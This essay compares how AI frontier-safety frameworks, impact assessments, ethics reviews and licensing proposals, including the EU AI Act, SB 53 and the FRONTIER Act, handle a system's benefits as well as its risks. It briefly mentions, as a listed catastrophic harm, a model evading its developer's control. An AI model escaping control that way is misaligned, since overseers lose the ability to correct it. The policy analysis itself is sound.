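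A company can reasonably compare a model's harm with what would happen without the model, but it must then do the same for the benefits. Suppose a model would bring 12 units of benefit and 10 of harm if it were the only one of its kind, but a rival already sells something very similar, so releasing the model adds only 1 unit of each. A company that made this adjustment for harm alone would calculate a net social value of 12 − 1 = 11, when the correct figure is 1 − 1 = 0. Anthropic partly avoids this mistake, because its first Risk Report focuses on benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. Google DeepMind's framework has no similar requirement for the benefits of open release.

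### What the law requires

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the new laws on frontier AI, which may help explain why the laws have much the same scope. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer identifies and analyses "systemic" risks, sets criteria for accepting them, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying this judgement. As with high-risk systems under the Act, the word "acceptable" might leave some room to consider benefits, but the developer doesn't have to show any.

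The code can nonetheless widen the range of harms that a company considers. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The code requires developers to consider harmful manipulation, which is closer to everyday products than biological weapons are. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes it.

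California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, developers must also publish its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments, but the state doesn't judge whether those uses are worthwhile.

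Under SB 53's own rule on marginal risk, developers may disregard the danger from information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model, such as a textbook. They may not disregard it merely because a competitor's chatbot provides similar information.

New York's RAISE Act came closer to including a benefit test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued about the EU's high-risk rules that a judgement of reasonableness can take account of how useful an activity is. Courts applying the New York wording might therefore have considered a model's benefits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and made the act similar to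 SB 53. From January 2027, it will mainly require developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act but says transparency alone is not enough. It wants governments to require developers of the most capable models to test for severe risks, use independent evaluators, and disclose their assessments and safety incidents. These requirements would make safety reviews stricter but would not add a review of benefits.

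### Safety cases and ethics assurance

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Railways and nuclear plants have long used safety cases. The writer begins with a main claim, divides it into narrower claims, and supports each with tests or analysis. For a frontier model, the main claim might be that its release will not significantly raise the chance of a biological attack. The writer could support this by arguing that the model refuses dangerous requests, that attackers can't reliably bypass its filters, and that thieves are unlikely to obtain its weights.

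Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry now rely on similar arguments, because it found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. Safety cases make reasoning easier to challenge, since critics can say exactly which claim they reject. But if the main claim is only about safety, the case will include no claim about the model's benefits for critics to challenge.

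*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and Marten Kaas, 2023) keeps the method but changes the main claim. It sets out an "ethics assurance" pattern, a template for arguing that using a system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. The template's main claim, which concerns justice, is that the benefits, the tolerable residual risks and any tolerable limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Separate arguments under this claim address benefit, harm and autonomy, and transparency supports them all.

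They apply the pattern to an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre. An ordinary safety case might show that the cars seldom hit anyone. The ethics pattern would also require the company to show who benefits. If passengers got cheap rides while pedestrians bore much of the risk and got nothing, the main claim could fail even though the cars seldom hit anyone. For AI-written job applications, the developer would have to count employers and able applicants among those affected, and Galdin and Silbert's results suggest that some of them lose.

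In this pattern, a lack of benefit can count against a system. But a fair distribution does not guarantee positive net social value. For example, a robotaxi company might share its gains fairly in a city where spending the same money on more buses would have done more good. The pattern also doesn't specify how much benefit is enough, so the outcome depends heavily on who assesses the finished argument and whether they have the power to reject it.

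### A general model has no single purpose

Developers have good reasons to keep their frameworks narrow. A pandemic started with an AI model's help could kill millions of people before anyone could correct the mistake, whereas an employer who finds cover letters uninformative can give applicants a test instead. Anthropic argues in its first Risk Report that concentrating on a few risks is a more promising way to develop robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin". OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Most of the ways a product can make society slightly worse off would not meet these criteria.

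Catastrophic risks are also supposed to be easier to test for than benefits, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. An evaluator can check how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how much it helps a novice in the laboratory, and there is no comparable test of a model's worth. But some assessments of risk also depend on subjective judgement. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once in 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic said it had needed more subjective assessments than it would like to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. If companies can make and explain such judgements about risk, difficulty alone is a weak reason for never making them about benefit.

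The strongest reason for leaving benefits out of these frameworks is that a general model has no single purpose to judge. A robotaxi company knows roughly who its passengers and nearby pedestrians will be, but the developer of a frontier model can't know before release how much of its use will be medical research and how much will be spam. Even a careful estimate of the model's net social value would mostly be a guess about how people will choose to use it. Developers sometimes make such broad judgements anyway, as Google DeepMind does when it considers open release, but a rule that made every release depend on them would be hard to apply consistently.

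This argument is much less persuasive for the products that developers build on their own models. Meta chose the purpose and audience of Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos it launched in 2025, so a reviewer could have asked what people would otherwise have watched or done, and who would gain or lose. The answer might have been favourable, since people enjoy short videos, but testing the underlying model for help with biological weapons could not have provided it. Meta does test for more than catastrophic risks, and it checked its model Muse Spark for problems with violence, child safety and political balance before release, but those checks also concern harm.

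Anthropic's account of its benefits shows that a developer can assess particular uses. Anthropic names the scientific tools it has built and counts the scientists who use them. In 2024, it also planned to consider how beneficial the intended use was when vetting partners who needed looser safeguards. A developer that can assess the uses it is proudest of could also assess its other products.

The argument about purpose is also weaker for models that a company uses only internally. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's August report covers an internal-only model, known only as "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic controls who uses this model and can see what they do with it. To the extent that its users build better AI with it, its value depends largely on whether faster AI development is good, the question Anthropic left open in February.

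Developers can reply that these frameworks are only one part of how they review their work. Google, for instance, also has AI Principles that apply to its products. This is a fair reason to leave everyday benefits out of a document about catastrophes, if someone with the power to stop a product considers those benefits elsewhere.

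## What do impact assessments ask about purpose and benefit?

Most people who complete an AI impact assessment must state the system's purpose, and many must also say what good it will do. Some only have to record the benefit, a few may proceed only if it is large enough, and others don't have to mention it. The rules mostly apply to governments, researchers and organisations that handle personal data, so a company could launch the cover-letter tool without completing most of these assessments.

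### Benefits left out or left unscored

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance will have to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They don't have to name a benefit or consider an alternative, so they could accurately complete the assessment for a system that achieves nothing. They must notify a regulator of the results but don't have to wait for permission.

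Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use software to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a payment. The questionnaire, explained in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Under the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for completing it and publishing the results before the system goes into production.

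The questions about benefit are broad. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), respondents describe the system's expected positive impacts on "clients and Canadian society". They also say whether they considered processes without automation, why they preferred automation, and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. These answers could supply much of the information needed to estimate net social value.

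The multiple-choice options lean towards automation, though. Respondents can rate a system as slightly, moderately or very effective at meeting clients' needs, but not as ineffective. The listed consequences of not deploying it are all bad, such as higher costs or slower service. Anyone who thinks nothing would be lost has to say so under "Other".

Expected benefit, however large, also doesn't lower a system's risk score. A department adds up points for risk, to a maximum of 169. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for mitigation, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels the system receives. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, "high impact". If it also earns 62 points for mitigation, just over the 80% mark, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Staff who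 don't know the answer to a question choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance of a risk can make a system look safer.

The level determines which safeguards the department needs, including how much human involvement and outside review. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. Systems below Level III need no special approval. One completed assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, lists "None" under approval to operate. Ministers could refuse a Level IV system because it would do too little good, but they would have to judge that from the written answers, since the score measures only risk and mitigation.

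### A short-lived benefit test in the United States

US federal agencies briefly had to go further. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. For AI that could affect people's rights or safety, agencies had to document the expected benefit, preferably with figures they could check after deployment, such as shorter waiting times. They then had to compare the benefits with the risks, and could not use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the risks".

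The agency also had to test the AI in realistic conditions, and could use it only if the tests showed that it would achieve its expected benefits. Someone who had not been directly involved in developing the system then had to check that the expected benefits outweighed the potential risks. If the AI could affect people's rights, the agency also had to consult the affected communities. It had to abandon the use if it decided, based on their feedback, that the AI would do more harm than good.

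This was close to a justification test, but it had gaps. Most of the instructions not to use an AI system used "should" rather than "must", and an agency's chief AI officer could waive some requirements. The suggested measures of benefit concerned the agency's own mission. Agencies that couldn't quantify the benefit were to show that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies, but the memorandum did not clearly require this of agencies that could. An AI tutor could therefore pass even if human tutors would do more good for the same money.

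Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt these practices. Four months later, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (AGORA, 2025). Agencies still write an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI that includes its expected benefit, but they now compare that benefit with their existing processes and add costs and any expected savings. The new memorandum drops the instruction not to use AI whose benefits fail to outweigh its risks. An independent reviewer within the agency comments on concerns and gaps in the assessment, and the responsible official then signs to accept the risk.

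An agency must still stop using a high-impact system if it has not followed the required practices and has no waiver. So it must stop if the assessment is missing, but not if the assessment shows that the system does little good.

The new memorandum is better in one respect, which is that agencies consider the effects of not using AI as well as the effects of using it. This is closer to the comparison needed to judge net social value. It could favour a worthwhile system where the existing manual process is slow or unfair. Officials who had to prove a clear benefit before every use might have kept such processes for too long.

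Chief AI officers also now "serve as change agents and AI advocates", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), although they remain responsible for reducing the risks of high-impact AI. Advocates can still reject a bad project, but they are less likely to look for reasons to reject one.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, found that agencies and vendors could have trouble deciding when in the purchasing process to assess risks and impacts. If an agency signs a contract before considering whether the product would be beneficial, changing its mind will be expensive.

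### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies as well as governments. It requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation describes what it will do with the data and why, identifies the risks and safeguards, and assesses the "necessity and proportionality" of the processing in relation to its purposes.

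Processing is necessary only if a less intrusive method wouldn't achieve the same aim. A school that can record attendance by calling a register will struggle to show that it needs to scan children's faces. Processing is proportionate if the aim is important enough to justify the intrusion. Canadian officials may simply record that they considered other methods, but an organisation that fails either test here can't lawfully go ahead with the plan as it stands. If a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can prohibit the processing.

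The organisation chooses the purpose, which must be legitimate but need not be good for society. A video app's developer could show that the app needs viewing histories to recommend clips that keep people watching, without asking whether people should watch more clips. The test also matters only to the extent that a product uses personal data. A tool that made job applications less informative could pass easily if it stored almost nothing about its users.

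The flow chart in the Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) begins with a stage called "Why?", which covers the reason for the project, its objectives and the values behind it. Dutch officials then consider the data and the algorithm, followed by how people will use the results. In the last part, they identify which fundamental rights the system would infringe, how seriously, and whether its aims justify the infringement. They complete the assessment successfully only if this last part "comes out positive".

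An unconvincing purpose can therefore stop a system that infringes rights. If officials find no infringement, they have nothing to justify, and a weak answer to "Why?" has no set consequence. The most generous reading of "acceptable" risk in the AI Act has the same limit.

Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) present the revised Dutch assessment, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, as a tool for both discussion and decisions. It can also be used for algorithms that involve no AI. People from different disciplines complete it together, which gives a sceptical lawyer or caseworker a chance to ask why the organisation wants the system. But that organisation usually runs the discussion.

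### Social value in China's ethics reviews

China's rules for reviewing the ethics of science and technology, in force since December 2023, make social value a condition of approval. They cover AI research and development that raises ethical risks. A review committee must check that the proposed work has scientific and social value, that its goals would contribute to human wellbeing and sustainable development, and that its risks are reasonable given its benefits. The committee can approve the work, require changes or reject it.

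For some sensitive projects, outside experts must also review the committee's decision. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules specifically for AI that build on this system.

A Chinese committee can thus reject a project that is safe but pointless, which few of the Western reviewers described here have explicit authority to do. This power may be weaker in practice, because the committee normally belongs to the university or company that wants to do the work, and "social value" is vague enough that almost any applicant could claim some. The committee does not have to show that the project is better than the best alternative. It reviews research and development, so its approval is not a judgement on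 every product that might follow.

A vague test can also make it too easy to reject a project. A committee could reject one because the government would dislike the results, and say the project lacked social value. This worry is more than theoretical because the list of sensitive projects emphasizes public opinion.

### What research ethics boards may not consider

US rules on research with human subjects take nearly the opposite approach. Under the Common Rule, the regulation that most federal agencies apply to the research they fund, an institutional review board must approve a study before it begins. The board checks that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But when assessing risks, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research,"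 such as effects on public policy.

If researchers wanted to test a chatbot that changes voters' minds, the board would ask whether participants had consented, whether their answers would stay private, and whether the researchers would correct any false claims afterwards. It could count what the study would teach us about persuasion as a benefit, but it could not count as a risk the possibility that political campaigns would later use the method on millions of people.

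There are good reasons for this exclusion. Review boards exist to protect the people in a study, and their members have no special ability to predict how others will use the results decades later. A board that could consider effects on public policy might also block research because it disliked the expected conclusions. These reasons are stronger for studying an existing social problem than for developing a tool that somebody plans to use next year.

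Much AI research never reaches a review board, because working with public datasets often does not count as human subjects research. Researchers at Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review to address harms that the boards leave out. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described its first year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021.

Researchers receive no money from a participating grant programme until they complete the review. They submit a short statement about their project's risks to society with their grant application. For each risk, they propose a general principle for reducing it and explain how they will apply that principle in their own work. The programme first judges the proposals on their merits. A panel of academics from fields such as medicine, philosophy, computer science and political science then reads the statements of the likely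 winners and can ask for changes.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals to an AI grant programme at Stanford, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It asked ten of the 35 teams seeking smaller grants to revise or discuss their plans further, and eventually cleared every proposal. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to include the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data.

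All 26 researchers who responded to a survey were willing to use the process again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%, and the researchers were reporting on their own work. Still, this is fairly good evidence that people will reconsider a project when their funding depends on it, and that they don't necessarily resent being asked.

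The Stanford panel fills only part of the gap, because it considers harm to society while the grant programme separately considers the promise of the research. Nobody has to weigh the harm against the promise, so a team can pass by reducing the risks of a project that would do little good.

### Two attempts to ask about value directly

Two methods published in 2026 put more of the comparison in one place. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, the question about a "realistic net benefit" is one of several about value. Outside assessors also ask whether the AI system outperforms the status quo and alternatives without AI. The top mark requires strong reason to think the system is better on every key dimension, such as scale and speed. Assessors also ask whether its positive effects outside the organisation outweigh the negative ones, considering who receives them and how they change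 over time.

If a project went ahead despite strong evidence that its positive effects do not outweigh the negative, it gets the lowest mark for that item. But the assessors give every item equal weight, so this one counts no more than how well the software fits the company's workflow. They finish with an overall grade and recommendations, which the organisation is free to ignore.

Two members of the research team tried the method on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, and seven about a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who mostly found the method sound and usable.

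The interviews about the document tool revealed problems that a safety review could miss. The company had started the project partly to show that it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The developers had not consulted the intended users properly, and one interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool did badly in testing, and the company never deployed it.

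The public agency had not yet finished testing its housing system. A staff member who would use it wanted concrete information about its effects on people who needed housing, but had no way to get that information. The researchers did not interview people who needed housing or collect performance data or technical documents for either system. The trial therefore shows that the questions can expose a weak case for a product, but not that assessors can measure the product's worth.

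One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The researchers suggest doing the assessment early, when changes are cheaper. That would help, but a company has little reason to pay an outsider to tell it that its new product is unnecessary.

*Impact Matters!* instead describes an audit of projects already in use, particularly those that claim to use AI "for good". The researchers developed it with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, an organisation that audits companies' contributions to the public interest. Auditors ask 218 questions over at least four interviews, two with someone who leads the project and two with someone responsible for the technology. They can also speak to users and people affected by the system.

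Impact assessments include questions about what public interest the project serves, whether its team considered methods without algorithms, and what unintended effects the team has seen. Another question is what the team would do if money, natural resources and technical infrastructure were scarce, which helps show whether the project needs AI or merely has access to it. The auditors then rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-point scale from green to red. One criterion is whether there is convincing evidence that the project has achieved its intended outcomes.

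The auditors aim to inform public debate about whether a project is in the public interest, not to certify that it is. This avoids giving a handful of researchers the final say, but it also means that no rating leads to any particular action. When they submitted the paper, the auditors had completed two audits and planned to apply the method to 15 projects. They had learned that even projects with similar aims needed some different questions, but they did not report the two projects' scores. Audits also require the consent of a project's owners, who are less likely to agree if they expect to do badly.

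### Has an assessment ever stopped a project?

On paper, these instruments give reviewers very different powers:

| Instrument | What it covers on benefit | Who decides | Does a bad answer stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Nothing | The organisation using the system | No |
| Canada's assessment | Positive impacts on "clients and Canadian society" | Programme official; higher approval at Levels III and IV | Not automatically |
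| US M-24-10 (replaced in 2025) | Whether benefits "meaningfully outweigh the risks" | The agency, after independent review | It was supposed to |
| US M-25-21 | Expected benefit compared with existing processes | The official who accepts the risk | No |
| GDPR | "Necessity and proportionality" | The organisation; sometimes a regulator | Yes, in law |
| Dutch assessment | "Why?", and whether the aims justify infringing rights | The government organisation | It should, if rights are at stake |
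| China's ethics review | Scientific and social value | The institution's committee | Yes |
| US research ethics rule | Importance of the knowledge, without long-range harm | Review board | Yes, within those limits |
| Stanford's review | Nothing; covers risks to society | Faculty panel | It can block funding |
| Third-party assurance | Whether positive effects outweigh negative | Outside assessor, who only advises | No |
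| Public-interest audit | Link to the public interest; evidence of results | Outside auditors, who only rate | No |

There is little evidence that any of these assessments has stopped an AI project. One of the clearer cases is from France, where a regional government planned in 2019 to test facial recognition at the entrances of two secondary schools, in Nice and Marseille. It sent its data protection impact assessment to CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL objected that the plan was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the schools could control entry by less intrusive means, such as badges. In February 2020 a court in Marseille annulled the region's decision to go ahead.

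The region had completed the assessment and still wanted the gates. The outcome changed because outsiders with legal authority compared the same plan with using a badge. They did not have to work out the plan's total value to society, because a cheap alternative was obvious. Many AI products have no obvious substitute.

The Dutch trials were much larger but are harder to interpret. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from assessments at 15 government organisations. Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* reports that participants were often sceptical beforehand but came away with a good impression. They valued hearing legal, ethical and technical views together, although some found the process slow and some of the questions less relevant. These reactions count in favour of the discussions, but they don't show whether the assessments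 changed what participants planned to do.

The company had already shut down the document-tagging tool when the assessors arrived, so that case is not an example of a successful assessment either. Organisations abandon AI projects for many reasons, including cost and poor performance, so a project that ends soon after an assessment may not have ended because of it.

Impact assessments may also stop some weak projects without the public knowing. Canadian departments first complete their questionnaire at the start of the design phase, but they publish the final results only shortly before production. If a team answered the question about alternatives, realised a simpler form would do, and dropped the software, the public might never hear about it. Other teams may not propose a weak project because they know they will have to explain it. Governments could find out how often this happens by keeping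 a public list of the systems departments propose, including those they later drop and why they dropped them.

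## What would licensing proposals make an applicant prove?

Most proposals for licensing AI would require proof of safety, and some would also require proof that the product works. None clearly requires proof that society would be better off with the product. But under one bill in the US Congress, a model's benefits would be weighed against the risk of catastrophe, and a public statement calls for one technology to stay banned until the public supports it.

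Licensing shifts the burden of proof to applicants only for what the law requires them to prove. If the law covers only security and accuracy, a developer that can't demonstrate them can't get a licence, but doubts about whether the product is worth having don't affect the decision.

### Tutt's agency for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a US federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. He compared complex algorithms to drugs because even experts may not know exactly how either produces its effects. He expected lawsuits and criminal law to deal poorly with the harms such algorithms cause.

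The agency would classify algorithms by their design, their complexity and the harm they could do. It could restrict how people use an algorithm and make developers disclose information. It could also keep an algorithm off the market until the developer had proved in trials, to the agency's satisfaction, that it was safe and effective.

Requiring proof of efficacy would stop some worthless products, such as the melon app that only guesses. But a developer can pass by claiming very little. If the developer claims only that a program writes fifty versions of an advertising slogan, the program passes as long as it writes fifty, whether or not anyone needs them.

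Trials also tend to measure what happens to the people who use a product, which can be misleading when the product helps them by putting others at a disadvantage. Suppose ten equally able people apply for one job, so each has a 10% chance. In a trial, the developer gives one of them a letter-writing tool that raises their chance to 15%, and the trial is counted as a success. Once all ten have the tool, each is back at 10%, and the employer knows less about them than before. This matters less for most medicines, because one patient's recovery doesn't usually make another worse off.

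A safe but worthless product would therefore pass if it did what its developer claimed. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks, so an agency that did the same might be somewhat harder to satisfy. It would still need a way to count effects on people outside the trial.

### Malgieri and Pasquale's five requirements

Malgieri and Pasquale would make high-risk AI unlawful by default. Before selling a system, a provider would have to show that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A public authority would evaluate the provider's written justification and decide whether to authorise the system. The public could read the justification, or at least a summary.

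They drew on two European laws but found both too weak. The GDPR has useful principles, but it does not generally make organisations get permission before they process personal data in risky ways. The AI Act, then a draft, did require a check before sale, but they thought its list of high-risk systems was too rigid and the Act lacked a principle of fairness. They also thought providers should have to publish their reasoning.

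Malgieri and Pasquale want the check to happen before a product is released, and two cases from Italy show why. In early 2023 the country's data protection authority blocked Replika, an AI companion, and then ChatGPT, when many people were already using them. They think these decisions were warranted, but they also report that the blocks distressed many users, so the regulator risked harming people whether it acted or not.

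The timing of the decision can also change which choice is best for society. Suppose an AI companion would bring 2 units of benefit and 3 of harm, so society would be 1 unit better off without it. If a regulator waits until people depend on the product, and removing it would cause 4 units of distress, leaving it on sale is the better choice, at least in the short run. A regulator that decided before launch could refuse the product without causing that distress.

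Most of the five requirements have little to do with whether a product is worth having. Security and correctability are about preventing and repairing failures, and non-discrimination is about how a system treats different groups. Accuracy overlaps with efficacy, so requiring it would exclude some useless systems, but a system can be highly accurate at a task that nobody needed done.

Appropriateness is the most promising of the five requirements. Malgieri and Pasquale also say developers would have to show that their technology is not manipulative, unfair or "illegitimate in its lawful bases and purposes", which is probably the best guide to what "appropriate" means. Lawful bases and legitimate purposes are ideas from data protection law, and Malgieri and Pasquale would apply similar principles to AI systems that the GDPR doesn't cover.

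As with the GDPR's impact assessments, a legitimate purpose need not be a valuable one. In 2013, European regulators interpreted the phrase as it appeared in the law that the GDPR later replaced. They took it to mean a purpose that accords with the law in a broad sense, which can include customs and codes of ethics. Helping people apply for jobs and selling them perfume both clearly qualify.

An organisation also needs a lawful basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract. Another basis, "legitimate interests", lets it rely on its own interests or a third party's unless the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses override them. An employer who can no longer tell good applicants from bad ones is usually not one of those people. As the law is worded, a third party's interests can support the use of the data but can't count against it, so the employer's loss would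 not be weighed.

If a licensing authority interpreted "appropriate" in this way, it could reject systems that have illegitimate purposes or treat people unfairly, but it would not be judging net social value. Pasquale may have wanted more, since he considered licensing face recognition only for socially productive uses in his 2019 post on the LPE Project's blog. An authority that shared his aim could call an unproductive system inappropriate, but the provider could reasonably object that none of the five requirements was to show that its system was productive.

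The two readings could lead to different decisions about software that marks school essays, which is classed as high-risk under the AI Act. Suppose the software is as accurate as a teacher, treats every group alike and lets students appeal, but students write worse after a year because nobody discusses their work with them. The provider gets its licence on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading the authority could refuse the licence because the software makes education worse. The authority would then be judging net social value without instructions on which benefits to count or which alternative to compare the software with.

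The "justification" that Malgieri and Pasquale propose is mainly a demonstration that a system is lawful, fair and reliable. A safe, accurate system that served no useful purpose would probably pass. Their proposal is therefore not clearly a justification test, under which an applicant must show that an activity does more good than harm before anyone asks how to make it safer.

Many products would not need a licence. The proposal follows the draft AI Act's definition of high risk, which leaves out the cover-letter tool. Malgieri and Pasquale would also start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies and extend the regime gradually. For example, a provider might have to demonstrate fairness, accuracy and validity once its system affected more than a million people. This would make the regime easier to run, but by then the system would already be on the market, and some people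 may depend on it, as some Replika users did.

### Benefits in the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the US government later became more worried about overregulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Congress returned to the subject on 23 July 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill on frontier models with four colleagues from both parties. Obernolte's office announced the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

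The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, includes a benefit test in its first definition. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This definition explicitly ties "acceptable" to benefits, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves open whether the word implies anything about them.

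The two sides of the comparison differ greatly in scope. The bill's list of definitions omits "anticipated benefits", which could include new medicines, time saved at work, entertainment or the developer's profits. It is also unclear whose forecast counts. Developers know most about their models but also have the strongest reason to be optimistic.

By contrast, the bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. As in California's SB 53, a single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

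- The model helps someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Falls in share prices don't count as property damage. The definition also doesn't cover lost jobs, addiction or a labour market in which written applications have become uninformative. If a model contributed to 500 deaths in a year, each in a separate accident, it wouldn't cover those deaths either.

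Suppose a model has 10 units of expected benefit, 2 of expected catastrophic harm and 15 of other harms. It passes because 10 is greater than 2, although society would be 7 units better off without it:

FRONTIER Act: 10 − 2 = 8

All harms, compared with no model: 10 − 2 − 15 = −7

Like SB 53, the bill lets developers disregard the danger from information that people can already find in a textbook, but it makes no such adjustment for benefits. If a model explains ordinary chemistry as well as the textbook does, the definition doesn't stop the developer from counting the whole explanation as a benefit.

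Including benefits can make the test more permissive as well as stricter. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths, which is 1,000 expected deaths. If its developer credibly forecasts that the model will help researchers save 1,500 lives, the benefits outweigh the risk on this arithmetic, even if a cheap safeguard could halve the danger. An assessor might read "adequate to ensure" as requiring a wider margin, and regulations could add stricter requirements. Still, the definition itself would let a large enough benefit excuse a very large risk.

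TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a different approach, from a confidential draft that Politico obtained. Anthropic proposed that the government could block a model only if it threatened to cause at least as many deaths and injuries, or as much damage, as the FRONTIER Act specifies. A model below that threshold could stay on sale even if it did little good.

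### Who gets the licence?

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "licenses and oversees" them. Developers would not apply for permission to release each model.

The system licenses only auditors, and applicants have the burden of proof. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining how it will measure a developer's safeguards, correct deficiencies and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant would assess reach the acceptable level of mitigation.

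The auditors assess only the largest developers, which over the previous three years had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An auditor can lose its licence if models it verified fall short of the acceptable level. It has a defence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, but the developer failed to act.

In principle, an auditor has to compare benefits with risks, because the acceptable level depends on both. But the bill's requirements for the auditor's plan concern safeguards, governance and monitoring, and none specifically covers measuring benefits. The frameworks that developers must publish are likewise about catastrophic risks. An auditor may well test the risks carefully but rely on the developer's claims about the benefits.

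It is also unclear how an auditor would treat a useless model. Suppose a model has 1 unit of expected benefit and 2 of catastrophic risk, so it fails the test. The developer could pass by adding safeguards until the risk falls below 1, without making the model more useful, because the definition concerns whether mitigation is adequate. A worthless model that was already safe would also pass, because it would need no further mitigation.

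FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* reports that the government can suspend a model's development or deployment. This is not licensing, because a model stays lawful until an official uses that power.

### How the definition has changed

Obernolte and Trahan had published a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It already defined acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The 500 separate deaths might have counted under that definition. Adding the single-incident limit to the bill made it easier for benefits to outweigh the remaining risks.

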